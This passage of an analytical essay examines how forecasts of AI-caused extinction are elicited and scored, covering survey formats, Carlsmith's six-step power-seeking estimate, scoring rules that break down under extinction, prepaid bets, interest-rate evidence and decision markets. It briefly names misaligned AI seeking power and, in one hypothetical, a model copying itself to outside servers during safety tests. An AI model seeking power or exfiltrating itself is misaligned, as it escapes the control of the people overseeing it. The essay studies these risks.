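| Human extinction, public survey with odds and examples | About 1 in 15 million | 7.2 |

A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 15 million might reconsider after seeing that a royal flush is more than twenty times as likely. But the choice of comparisons also influences the answer, as the lightning example may have done. Logarithmic sliders have a similar problem. If one runs from 1 in a billion to certainty, its midpoint is about 1 in 30,000, while the midpoint of an ordinary slider is 50%. People who have no idea what to answer may choose a point near the middle of either slider.

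Researchers can test these formats only on risks with known frequencies, which rules out extinction. In their 1983 paper *Judged Lethality*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how deadly various illnesses and accidents were, using four mathematically equivalent formats. The estimates depended heavily on the format, but people ranked the dangers in much the same order in all four. If the same is true of existential risks, a survey's ranking of AI above asteroids is better evidence of what people think than its estimate for either risk.

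There is also a general reason to distrust extremely small estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the calculation is correct. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a forecaster's argument implies an extinction risk of 1 in 15 million, but the forecaster admits a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. The chance of a wrong argument then adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, about 150 times the original estimate. Ord and colleagues use safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to show how serious this problem can be.

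An interviewer could use the formula by asking forecasters how likely they are to be wrong and what the risk would be if they were. The formula gives much less support to an estimate like 5%, because a forecaster who starts at 1 in 15 million would need something like an even chance of being wrong and a 10% risk in that case to get there. Very few people who report such small odds would accept both.

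### Splitting a claim into steps

Forecasters can also divide a claim into a chain of steps, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It split the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and arrived at about 5%. The last two columns below show the total if every estimate is ten percentage points lower or higher, capped at 100%.

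| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's estimate | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
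| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could confidently say whether the probability of the third step is 30%, 40% or 50%, yet the highest overall probability is about eight times the lowest. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, many would cancel out, and the overall probability would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. But someone who is too optimistic about one step is likely to be too optimistic about the others, so the eightfold range is a real possibility.

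Splitting a claim into more steps can also lower the final estimate. A cautious person who never gives any step more than 80% will reach at most 26% after six steps and 7% after twelve, even if the twelve come from splitting each of the six in two. People may forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened. If two steps each have a 50% chance but always occur together, the chance of both is 50%, but multiplying the separate estimates gives 25%.

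A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster. Listing the routes separately and adding up their probabilities can make the total too high, as with Tversky and Koehler's causes of death. Someone could therefore push the estimate down by asking for a long chain of steps, or up by asking for a long list of routes.

Splitting a claim into steps is still useful for finding disagreements. Two people who give the claim 1% and 20% may discover that they differ only about one step, and can then argue about that.

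### Who answers

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It offered them $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part. About 15% of those invited responded. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from committed AI safety researchers.

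It is harder to rule out that some researchers refused because they thought the subject was silly. A tiny informal poll of people who declined the 2024 survey suggested that perhaps 10% of them objected to this kind of research. If 10% of non-respondents in 2023 would have answered zero and the rest would have answered like the participants, the median for everyone would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. That was 5%, the same as the participants' median. Only a much larger group of sceptics among the non-respondents would have changed it.

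A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median in the 40–60% range among people who answered a nearly identical question before attending a Harvard event on the subject. Other differences from the 2023 survey may have contributed: attendees chose from ranges instead of entering a number, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced for more than two years. But the main reason is very probably that people who are worried about AI extinction are more likely to go to an event about it.

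Selection can affect expert panels in subtler ways. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. The gap might mean that the experts were biased, or that people who take the risk seriously tend both to study it and to join the movement. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so its medians and those of AI Impacts summarize the views of different kinds of experts.

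Some critics object to asking for a probability of extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the 2023 survey's framing for promoting the idea that AI is an existential threat. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers instead answered an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Extinction was not the most common answer. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

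Answers to policy questions don't reveal credences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could easily agree, since even a 1% chance of killing everyone is a lot. Someone who puts it at 20% might disagree because they expect a less careful country to carry on.

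## Scoring forecasts by outcomes that come late or never

A forecaster who can be scored only if humanity survives does best to report no risk of extinction. Less extreme versions of this problem affect most long-range forecasts. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares equally about the score whichever way the question resolves. People often care more about their score under one outcome, because that outcome would bring their reward sooner, attract more attention, or make them more likely to be alive to enjoy it.

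### When one answer counts for more

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of $p$ in some event and values the score by a weight $a$ if the event happens and $b$ if it doesn't. If they report $q$, their expected Brier score, with those weights, is

$$a\,p\,(1-q)^2 + b\,(1-p)\,q^2.$$

This is lowest when

$$q = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

The log score and every other proper scoring rule lead to the same answer. Unequal weights change the forecaster's calculation exactly as a change in credence from $p$ to $q$ would, so a forecaster with credence $p$ should report $q$, which means multiplying their honest odds by $a/b$.

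| Weights | Best report with a credence of 1% | Best report with a credence of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ (nobody left to pay) | 0% | 0% |
| $a$ is half of $b$ | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| $a$ equals $b$ | 1% | 10% |
| $a$ is twice $b$ | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| $a$ is ten times $b$ | 9.2% | 52.6% |

Organizers who know the weights can undo the distortion. If $a$ is half of $b$, they can double the stakes when the event happens, or convert a report of 5.3% back into 10%. Neither method works when $a$ is zero. Multiplying a stake of zero still gives zero, and every credence short of certainty leads to a report of 0%, so organizers can't recover the credence from the report.

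The last row of the table is plausible because people go back after a disaster and look for whoever predicted it. If the public checks forecasts only after a catastrophe, someone who always predicts catastrophe will look better than a skilled forecaster. The statistician Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this the forecaster's dilemma in a 2017 paper.

### Impatient forecasters

A question like "Will AI cause a catastrophe before 2050?" can resolve as true on any day before the deadline, but as false only at the deadline. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards will therefore give "yes" more weight. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) illustrates this with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. Alice can win the match in the second or third game, but Bob can win only in the third. If the players are evenly matched, Alice's chance is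 75%. A forecaster who values points after the second game 10% more than points after the third should report 76.2% for Alice, or 23.8% for Bob.

Hoga and Lehmann also prove a more general theorem about forecasts of when something will happen. The forecaster gives the probability that the event will happen by each possible deadline and is scored by the sum of the Brier scores. If the score arrives as soon as the event happens and the forecaster discounts later rewards, the best report for every deadline is at least as high as the honest probability. The reports therefore make the event seem earlier and more likely than the forecaster believes.

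For example, a forecaster might be certain that artificial general intelligence will arrive within 20 years, consider every date in that period equally likely, and discount rewards by 5% a year. They believe there is a 50% chance that it arrives in the first ten years, but they maximize their expected discounted reward by reporting 62%. A forecaster with no patience should assign all their probability to the earliest possible date.

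Hoga and Lehmann tested whether real forecasters behave this way, using 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after it settles each question. Of these, 775 had fixed dates, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could be settled early only if the answer was yes, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. They compared how well 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds of question.

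When these forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time, but the events that could come early happened only 17.1% of the time. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's results on the two kinds of question. Balancing the topics mattered because elections accounted for a quarter of the fixed-date forecasts and less than 3% of the others, and people might be better at forecasting elections. In Hoga and Lehmann's fitted model, events that happen 70% of the time receive an average forecast of about 70% if the date is fixed and 79% if they can come early.

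The gap is convincing, but impatience may not be the whole explanation. With the fixed-date questions as a baseline, the weighted-score formula produces the difference at 25% only if $a$ is about 1.46 times $b$. The median forecast horizon was only 118 days. Even if every early event had brought the points forward by that long, this ratio would mean that forecasters value points today more than three times as much as points a year from now. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that most people exaggerate less than their incentives would justify, which would make the implied impatience even greater.

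Forecasters copying the crowd could also produce the gap. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that platforms reward people for repeating the crowd's forecast, which changes slowly because it averages new forecasts with old ones. An event's probability usually falls as the deadline approaches without it happening, so a slow-moving crowd forecast will be too high. Hoga and Lehmann argue that the gap isn't merely a bias in judgment, because forecasts were too low when the question asked whether something would *not* happen. A slow-moving crowd forecast would also be too low on those questions, so this evidence doesn't show whether copying caused the gap.

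Whatever the cause, the result matters for AI forecasts, which often concern events that could come at any time. It may not make them less accurate overall, since an upward bias can cancel a downward one. Only about 3% of the forecasts on events that could come early were about AI, and the sample excluded most of the long-range questions on Metaculus because they were still open.

Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies and find a drawback to each. One is to increase rewards over time to cancel the discounting, but this would complicate the payments and require organizers to know how impatient each forecaster is. For someone who discounts by 3% a year, a reward in 2100 would have to be about nine times as large as one today.

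Question setters could also replace "Will it happen before 2050?" with "Will it have happened by 1 January 2050?" and hold back all rewards until that day. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best choice for most purposes because it is simple. But forecasters won't care much about rewards on a distant date, and asking about a near date won't reveal what they think about the long run. Asking about several dates helps, though it gives a cruder picture than a full forecast of the timing. Reputational rewards also can't be held back, because a pundit can become famous on the day a prediction comes true.

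Without rewards, forecasters would have less reason to exaggerate but also less reason to work hard, and their reputations would still be at stake. Analysts could also correct the forecasts afterwards if they knew how much forecasters were misreporting.

### Why extinction is different from catastrophe

Impatience increases the weight on "yes", and the prospect of not surviving to collect a reward decreases it. Which effect is larger depends on how many people the event would kill. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 5% chance to some AI disaster by the end of 2100, thinks it is equally likely to happen in any of those years, and discounts rewards by 3% a year. If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster or their heirs will receive the reward in 2100.

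| Chance of collecting the reward if the disaster happens | Best report with a credence of 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 50% | 8.9% |
| 27% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 0% | 0% |

For a catastrophe that kills just over 10% of humans, the forecaster has an incentive to report three times the risk they believe, unless the disaster would also destroy the institution that would pay them. For extinction, the same forecaster has an incentive to report zero, however impatient they are. A tournament that paid this way would therefore tend to produce catastrophe forecasts that are too high and extinction forecasts that are too low.

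A forecaster who is 40 today will not live to collect a score in 2100. If they also don't care about their heirs, $b$ is practically zero. They can only receive a score in their lifetime if a catastrophe happens, so their best report is close to 100%. For extinction, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so the score gives them no reason to prefer one answer over another.

Reputation can still push extinction forecasts up, because people admire forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve. If an AI accident killed ten thousand people, someone who had put extinction at 50% would look wise, even though the extinction question would still be open. Someone who had said 0.1% would have to wait decades for equally dramatic support. A public figure might therefore have an incentive to exaggerate the risk, even though the same person would have an incentive to deny it in a tournament.

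### What forecasting platforms reward

Rewards can also encourage forecasters to misstate their beliefs on questions that resolve quickly. This matters for extinction forecasts because organizers identify superforecasters by their records on such questions. Sempere and Lawsen report that Good Judgment, which coined the term, recruits from the top 2% of forecasters on its public platform, Good Judgment Open. They prove that the platform's scoring rule was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

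Even a proper rule can encourage people to avoid difficult questions if the platform ranks them by their average score. An event with a true probability of 10% gives a perfect forecaster an expected Brier score of 0.09. Someone whose average is 0.09 should therefore skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the exact probability. Measuring forecasters against the crowd doesn't fully solve this. If the crowd forecasts 5% for an event that a forecaster knows is impossible, reporting 0% beats the crowd's score by so little that it would lower a good forecaster's average lead. This discourages good forecasters from answering questions about extinction, where telling 5% from almost zero is important.

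When Sempere and Lawsen were writing, Metaculus's points system encouraged people to answer as many questions as possible. One of them, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by always copying the crowd's median.

Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress offered $50,000 in prizes, and few participants explained their reasoning in the first round. The organizers then required at least three comments from each person. A leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that "it's better for me not to share." The lack of explanations is a serious loss when the question is about extinction, because readers can't check the forecast against an outcome and can only judge the reasoning. A high rank is still some evidence of skill, but it may partly reflect choosing questions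 well, copying, or keeping good information private.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, but the optimist can pay the pessimist in advance. The pessimist spends the money now and pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

Suppose the optimist pays $1 and the pessimist promises to repay $R$ dollars, adjusted for inflation. Let $g$ be the amount that $1 would grow to by the repayment date in a safe investment, and assume that, apart from the risk of doom, the pessimist values $1 now as much as $g$ dollars on that date. The pessimist has to repay only if the world survives, which has probability $1-p$, so the bet breaks even when

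$$(1-p)\,R = g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = 1 - \frac{g}{R}.$$

A pessimist with a higher credence than this gains from the bet, on average.

In the best-known example, from January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a repeat of the bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date.

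| Growth of a safe investment, after inflation | Break-even credence, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even credence, 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 50% | 50% |
| 1% a year | 43% | 48% |
| 2% a year | 35% | 46% |
| 3% a year | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% a year | 0% | 38% |

At 2% growth, accepting the bet with Caplan would suggest that Yudkowsky's credence that AI would end the world by 2030 was above 35%. But Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's announcement that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The terms required Caplan to mention this hope.

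Caplan's side of the bet is no more informative. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, extinction would have made those savings worthless too. The bet therefore beats saving whenever $R$ exceeds $g$, whatever he thinks about AI. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

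The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how this differed from any other loan. Financially, it hardly differs. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a real rate of 2% should have done that instead of borrowing from Caplan at 5.5%, since neither lender can collect after the end of the world.

Prepaid bets are also useless for measuring small credences. If a safe investment grows by 2% a year, someone with a 5% credence in doom within four years should be willing to borrow at up to about 3.3%. Lenders routinely charge risky borrowers more than those extra 1.3 percentage points to cover the chance of default. A 5% chance of default costs the lender as much as a 5% chance of doom, and a borrower who expects the world to end may be especially likely to have spent everything by the repayment date.

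People may also accept such a bet for reasons other than profit. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet in which the optimist, who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of Colbourn's heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation. The break-even credence in extinction is about 46%. But Colbourn, who supports the campaign, wanted the bet to be large enough to attract attention, and someone who believes that the campaign makes extinction less likely could reasonably accept at a much lower credence.

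### What interest rates can reveal

A government bond is also a loan that nobody will repay after extinction. If enough investors expected doom, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world, for good or ill. They begin with a standard formula from economics,

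$$r = \rho + \sigma c,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, $c$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\sigma$ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. The risk of death is part of $\rho$. Growth matters because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 1\%$, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

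In their extinction example, a person sees a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year and otherwise expects the same income as today. This person should be willing to borrow $10 now and repay up to $20 in a year. The break-even formula for prepaid bets gives the same result with $g = 1$ and $R = 2$.

Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites research from Malawi, where people responded to a new AIDS treatment that increased life expectancy by saving more and spending more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

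Chow and colleagues calculated what the interest rate would be if investors agreed with researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which gave transformative AI a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year. They assumed that such AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to come soon or investors were making an enormous mistake. By their estimate, traders could earn about $1 trillion by correcting it.

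Real rates have risen a lot since then. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that an August 2026 auction of 30-year inflation-protected US bonds had the highest real yield for that type of bond in nearly 25 years. This is about 1.4 percentage points above the rate at the end of 2022. In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points. But Tipswatch attributes most of the 2026 increase to inflation, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) links large jumps in real yields to US tariffs and the war with Iran, so the increase may not mean that investors have started to take transformative AI seriously.

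Even a rise in interest rates that was entirely due to AI would be weak evidence about extinction. When Chow and colleagues changed the probability that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, their model's interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A low rate is more informative than a high one, because a high rate could mean that investors expect either to die or to become rich, while a low rate is evidence against both.

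The effect may also be too small to detect. Evan Hubinger's minimum of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, and would add roughly one percentage point to the ten-year rate if all investors shared it. The AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100, would add about 0.04 points. Long-term yields briefly moved by twice that amount just before the August auction. Interest rates might therefore reveal a widespread belief that doom is likely and near, but not the smaller credences that most experts report.

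Some objections concern the traders who are supposed to correct a mistaken price. A trader who bets that interest rates will rise profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. If AI kills everyone without warning, the trade never pays. That outcome therefore gets zero weight, as it does in the scoring formula, and people who expect a sudden end have little reason to trade on their belief. Chow and colleagues accept this point but reply that it doesn't affect borrowing, since a pessimist can borrow and spend now whether or not anyone else comes to agree.

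Caplan makes fun of AI pessimists for not borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he says they would if they believed their own forecasts. The argument is fair against someone who is nearly certain of doom. But someone who puts the probability of doom at 30% sees a 70% chance of having to live with the debt, and may not want many extra luxuries anyway. Banks also limit how much people can borrow, so even if a group of pessimists is sincere, its borrowing may be too small to affect a Treasury market worth many trillions of dollars.

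Economists also disagree about whether transformative AI would raise interest rates. If people are unsure whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. But Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that richer households will control more of the AI labor that replaces human workers. Households therefore compete for wealth, which raises interest rates before the technology arrives, even if nobody expects to die.

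Extinction risk has the same effect in these models, but that effect is much harder to separate from everything else. Comparing investments doesn't help either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that extinction risk cancels out of the price ratio between any two assets that pay on the same date, because extinction would make both worthless.

Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how US bond yields changed around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, they should have risen if each new model had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of doom. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected artificial general intelligence sooner. It remained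 when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one release, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected growth or reduced the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. If all 30 releases reduced that probability rather than expected growth, the reductions would total 2.9 points, so investors must have started with a probability of at least 2.9% a year. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate that averaged 0.7% in 2022, since that probability alone should have pushed the rate above 2.9% unless something else was holding it down. Andrews and Farboodi find their estimates surprisingly large too. They discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save most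 of their income, or AI making US government debt safer, and say they can't tell from their data which is correct.

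## Conditional and counterfactual claims

Prepaid bets and interest rates can at best show how likely people think doom is overall. A government that wants to know the risk with and without a pause in training more powerful AI models could ask forecasters for both numbers, but "How high is the risk if governments adopt a pause?" is a different question from "How high would the risk be if we imposed a pause?" Forecasters can be correct in saying both that the risk is higher if governments adopt a pause than if they don't, and that imposing a pause would lower it.

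### Why a helpful pause can look dangerous

The first question is about a conditional probability, $P(C \mid \text{pause})$, where $C$ is a catastrophe. This probability reflects whatever we would learn from governments' decision to pause. The second is about the effect of the pause itself, and statisticians write the corresponding probability as $P(C \mid \text{do(pause)})$. The two can differ. For example, people who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't, because they are more likely to be seriously ill or injured already.

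Suppose AI development is either dangerous or fairly safe, and governments have some secret evidence about which it is. They are then more likely to pause it if it is dangerous.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 30% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 2% |

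A pause reduces the risk in both worlds. The overall chance of a pause is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 24\%$, and two-thirds of that comes from the dangerous world. Without a pause, the chance that the world is dangerous is only about 5%. The honest conditional forecasts are therefore

$$P(C \mid \text{pause}) = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.30 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.01 \approx 20\%,$$

$$P(C \mid \text{no pause}) \approx 0.053 \times 0.40 + 0.947 \times 0.02 \approx 4\%.$$

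Imposing a pause in both worlds would give a risk of $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 6.8\%$, and forbidding one in both would give $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 9.6\%$. A minister who misread the conditional forecasts would conclude that a pause makes catastrophe five times as likely, when it cuts the risk by more than a quarter. The forecasts are still correct, because catastrophe would follow about 20% of pauses.

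*Confounding* occurs when a hidden fact affects both the decision and the outcome. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, shows how it could lead a society that governs by prediction markets to make the wrong decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives an example about nuclear war. If Donald Trump ordered the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, people would worry about clashes with Russia, but they would also infer that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. A forecast of nuclear war conditional on the order would combine both concerns.

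Marcus Williams's reported 70% risk of extinction without regulation and the fivefold ratio between rapid and slow AI progress are ambiguous in the same way. There might be no regulation because governments saw little evidence of danger, or because they were too disorganized to respond.

Forecasters who shared the governments' evidence would put the risk at 30% with a pause and 40% without one in the dangerous world, or 1% and 2% in the safe one, and either pair would show that the pause helps. Question writers can approximate this by including the evidence in the condition. For example, they can ask about the risk with and without a pause if safety tests show a model copying itself to outside servers. But they need to guess correctly which evidence governments will respond to.

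### Called-off bets

The usual way to reward a conditional forecast is with a called-off bet, which Baratgin describes as part of de Finetti's route to defining conditional probability. Suppose a ticket costs $x$ dollars and pays $1 if a catastrophe follows a pause, with a full refund if there is no pause. The buyer's expected gain is

$$P(\text{pause})\,\big[P(C \mid \text{pause}) - x\big],$$

so the break-even price is exactly the conditional probability. The conditional Brier score works the same way, scoring a forecast only if its condition comes true. Both give people a reason to be honest as long as their forecasts don't affect the decision.

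A buyer's expected profit falls as the condition becomes less likely. If a ticket costs 15 cents and is really worth 20, the buyer gains only 1.2 cents on average, a return of 8%, because they get a refund 76% of the time. If the platform holds the money for five years, the buyer earns about 1.6% a year, less than the 4% from the savings account that *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* uses as a comparison.

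In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such bets to make decisions. A *decision market* has one market for each possible action. The decision maker chooses an action based on the prices, and the organizers refund bets on the actions not taken. Dynomight argues that letting the prices determine the decision does not remove the confounding. In one thought experiment, everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. After a week of trading, the organizers flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads.

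Coin A is slightly better, but traders should pay more for B if they expect someone to discover whether it always lands heads or always lands tails before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizers will flip it, and its buyers will collect. If it always lands tails, its buyers will get their money back. A user of the prediction site Manifold ran this market, revealing the truth about B a day before the close, and traders pushed B's price up to about 90%.

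Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that B's price was badly biased. He calls this *decision selection bias* and says it arises when new information appears after people set prices but before someone makes the decision. Dynomight acknowledged that the final prices reflected the coins' true chances, but proposed a variant of the experiment. Hanson agrees that this variant can produce biased prices right up to the decision. Each day, there is a small chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organizers reveal what B is. B's buyers get a refund only if the reveal comes first and shows tails, which has about a 20% chance of happening. A ticket on B is therefore worth $0.59/0.795$, or about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. Because B's price is higher, the organizers flip B, the worse coin, if the market closes before the reveal.

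Hanson thinks real decision markets can avoid the problem if decision makers learn nothing new between seeing the price and deciding. He says they should announce when they will decide, people with inside information should be able to trade, and "wait" should be one of the options. This seems workable for a company choosing a chief executive. But for an AI pause, officials would have to trade on classified evidence about AI models, and governments would have to learn nothing new between the last trade and the decision.

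### Why forecasters might mislead the decision maker

Forecasters who can influence the decision have a second reason to be dishonest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is one-third.

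If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because experts earn money only by improving the forecast for the chosen action. But if the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The expert loses no points for the false claim about wind because nobody ever tests it.

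A single forecaster with no earlier forecast to improve on has an incentive to steer people toward whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose one AI policy leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe and another a 97% risk. An honest forecast leads to the first policy and an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who claims that the first policy has a 99% risk gets the government to choose the second, and can expect a score of 0.03. (Few forecasters would do this for a better Brier score, but the score does reward it.)

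Chen and colleagues prove that decision makers can avoid these incentives only by giving every action some chance of being the one they take. They must then divide the score by that chance. If $d_a$ is the chance of action $a$ and $s_a$ is the forecaster's expected score if they take it, the overall expected score is

$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{s_a}{d_a} = \sum_a s_a.$$

The chances cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing them and should forecast honestly for every action. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. Students will put equal effort into every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked.

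Payments can encourage honest reports about every action only if each action has some chance of being taken. Two people who disagree only about an action that will never be taken expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can give both of them a reason to report honestly. Dynomight uses a similar argument to show that changing the payouts can't fix a market that refunds bets below a certain price.

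### What a 1% chance would cost

Suppose a government will use a lottery to decide whether to pause, with a 99% chance of a pause. The result doesn't depend on which world we are in, so the lottery also removes the confounding, and an honest forecaster reports 6.8% with a pause and 9.6% without.

| What happens | Probability | Brier penalty after division |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, no catastrophe | 92.3% | 0.005 |
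| Pause, catastrophe | 6.7% | 0.88 |
| No pause, no catastrophe | 0.9% | 0.92 |
| No pause, catastrophe | 0.1% | 81.7 |

About half of the expected penalty comes from the last row, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. If each point costs $1,000, the forecaster must be able to pay $81,700. The organizers can offer rewards instead of penalties, but then they must have a hundred times the usual reward available. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the organizers' worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero.

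The lottery is also dangerous. In this example, skipping the pause raises the risk of a catastrophe by 2.8 percentage points, and a catastrophe kills more than 800 million people. A 1% chance of skipping the pause therefore causes at least 224,000 deaths on average. Reducing the chance to one in a million lowers that to about 22, but then the organizers must multiply the score by a million.

No government will randomize major decisions about AI. Chen and colleagues call randomizing "simply not credible behavior" even for a manager choosing between two software developers. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. But nobody would expect a government to go ahead with AI development it considered too dangerous because a lottery selected that option. Governments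 could randomize smaller decisions, such as which AI companies get an extra safety inspection, and score forecasts of reported accidents.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several alternatives to a lottery. In one of them, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two forecasters compete and each receives their own score minus the other's. Choosing an easily predictable policy would help both equally, so neither gains from steering the government toward it. This can lead the government to the best policy without a lottery, but forecasts for the policy it rejects may still be wrong. Hudson shows that the government can get honest forecasts for every policy if it chooses one that the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. But a small random error in one forecast could then make the government choose a terrible policy.

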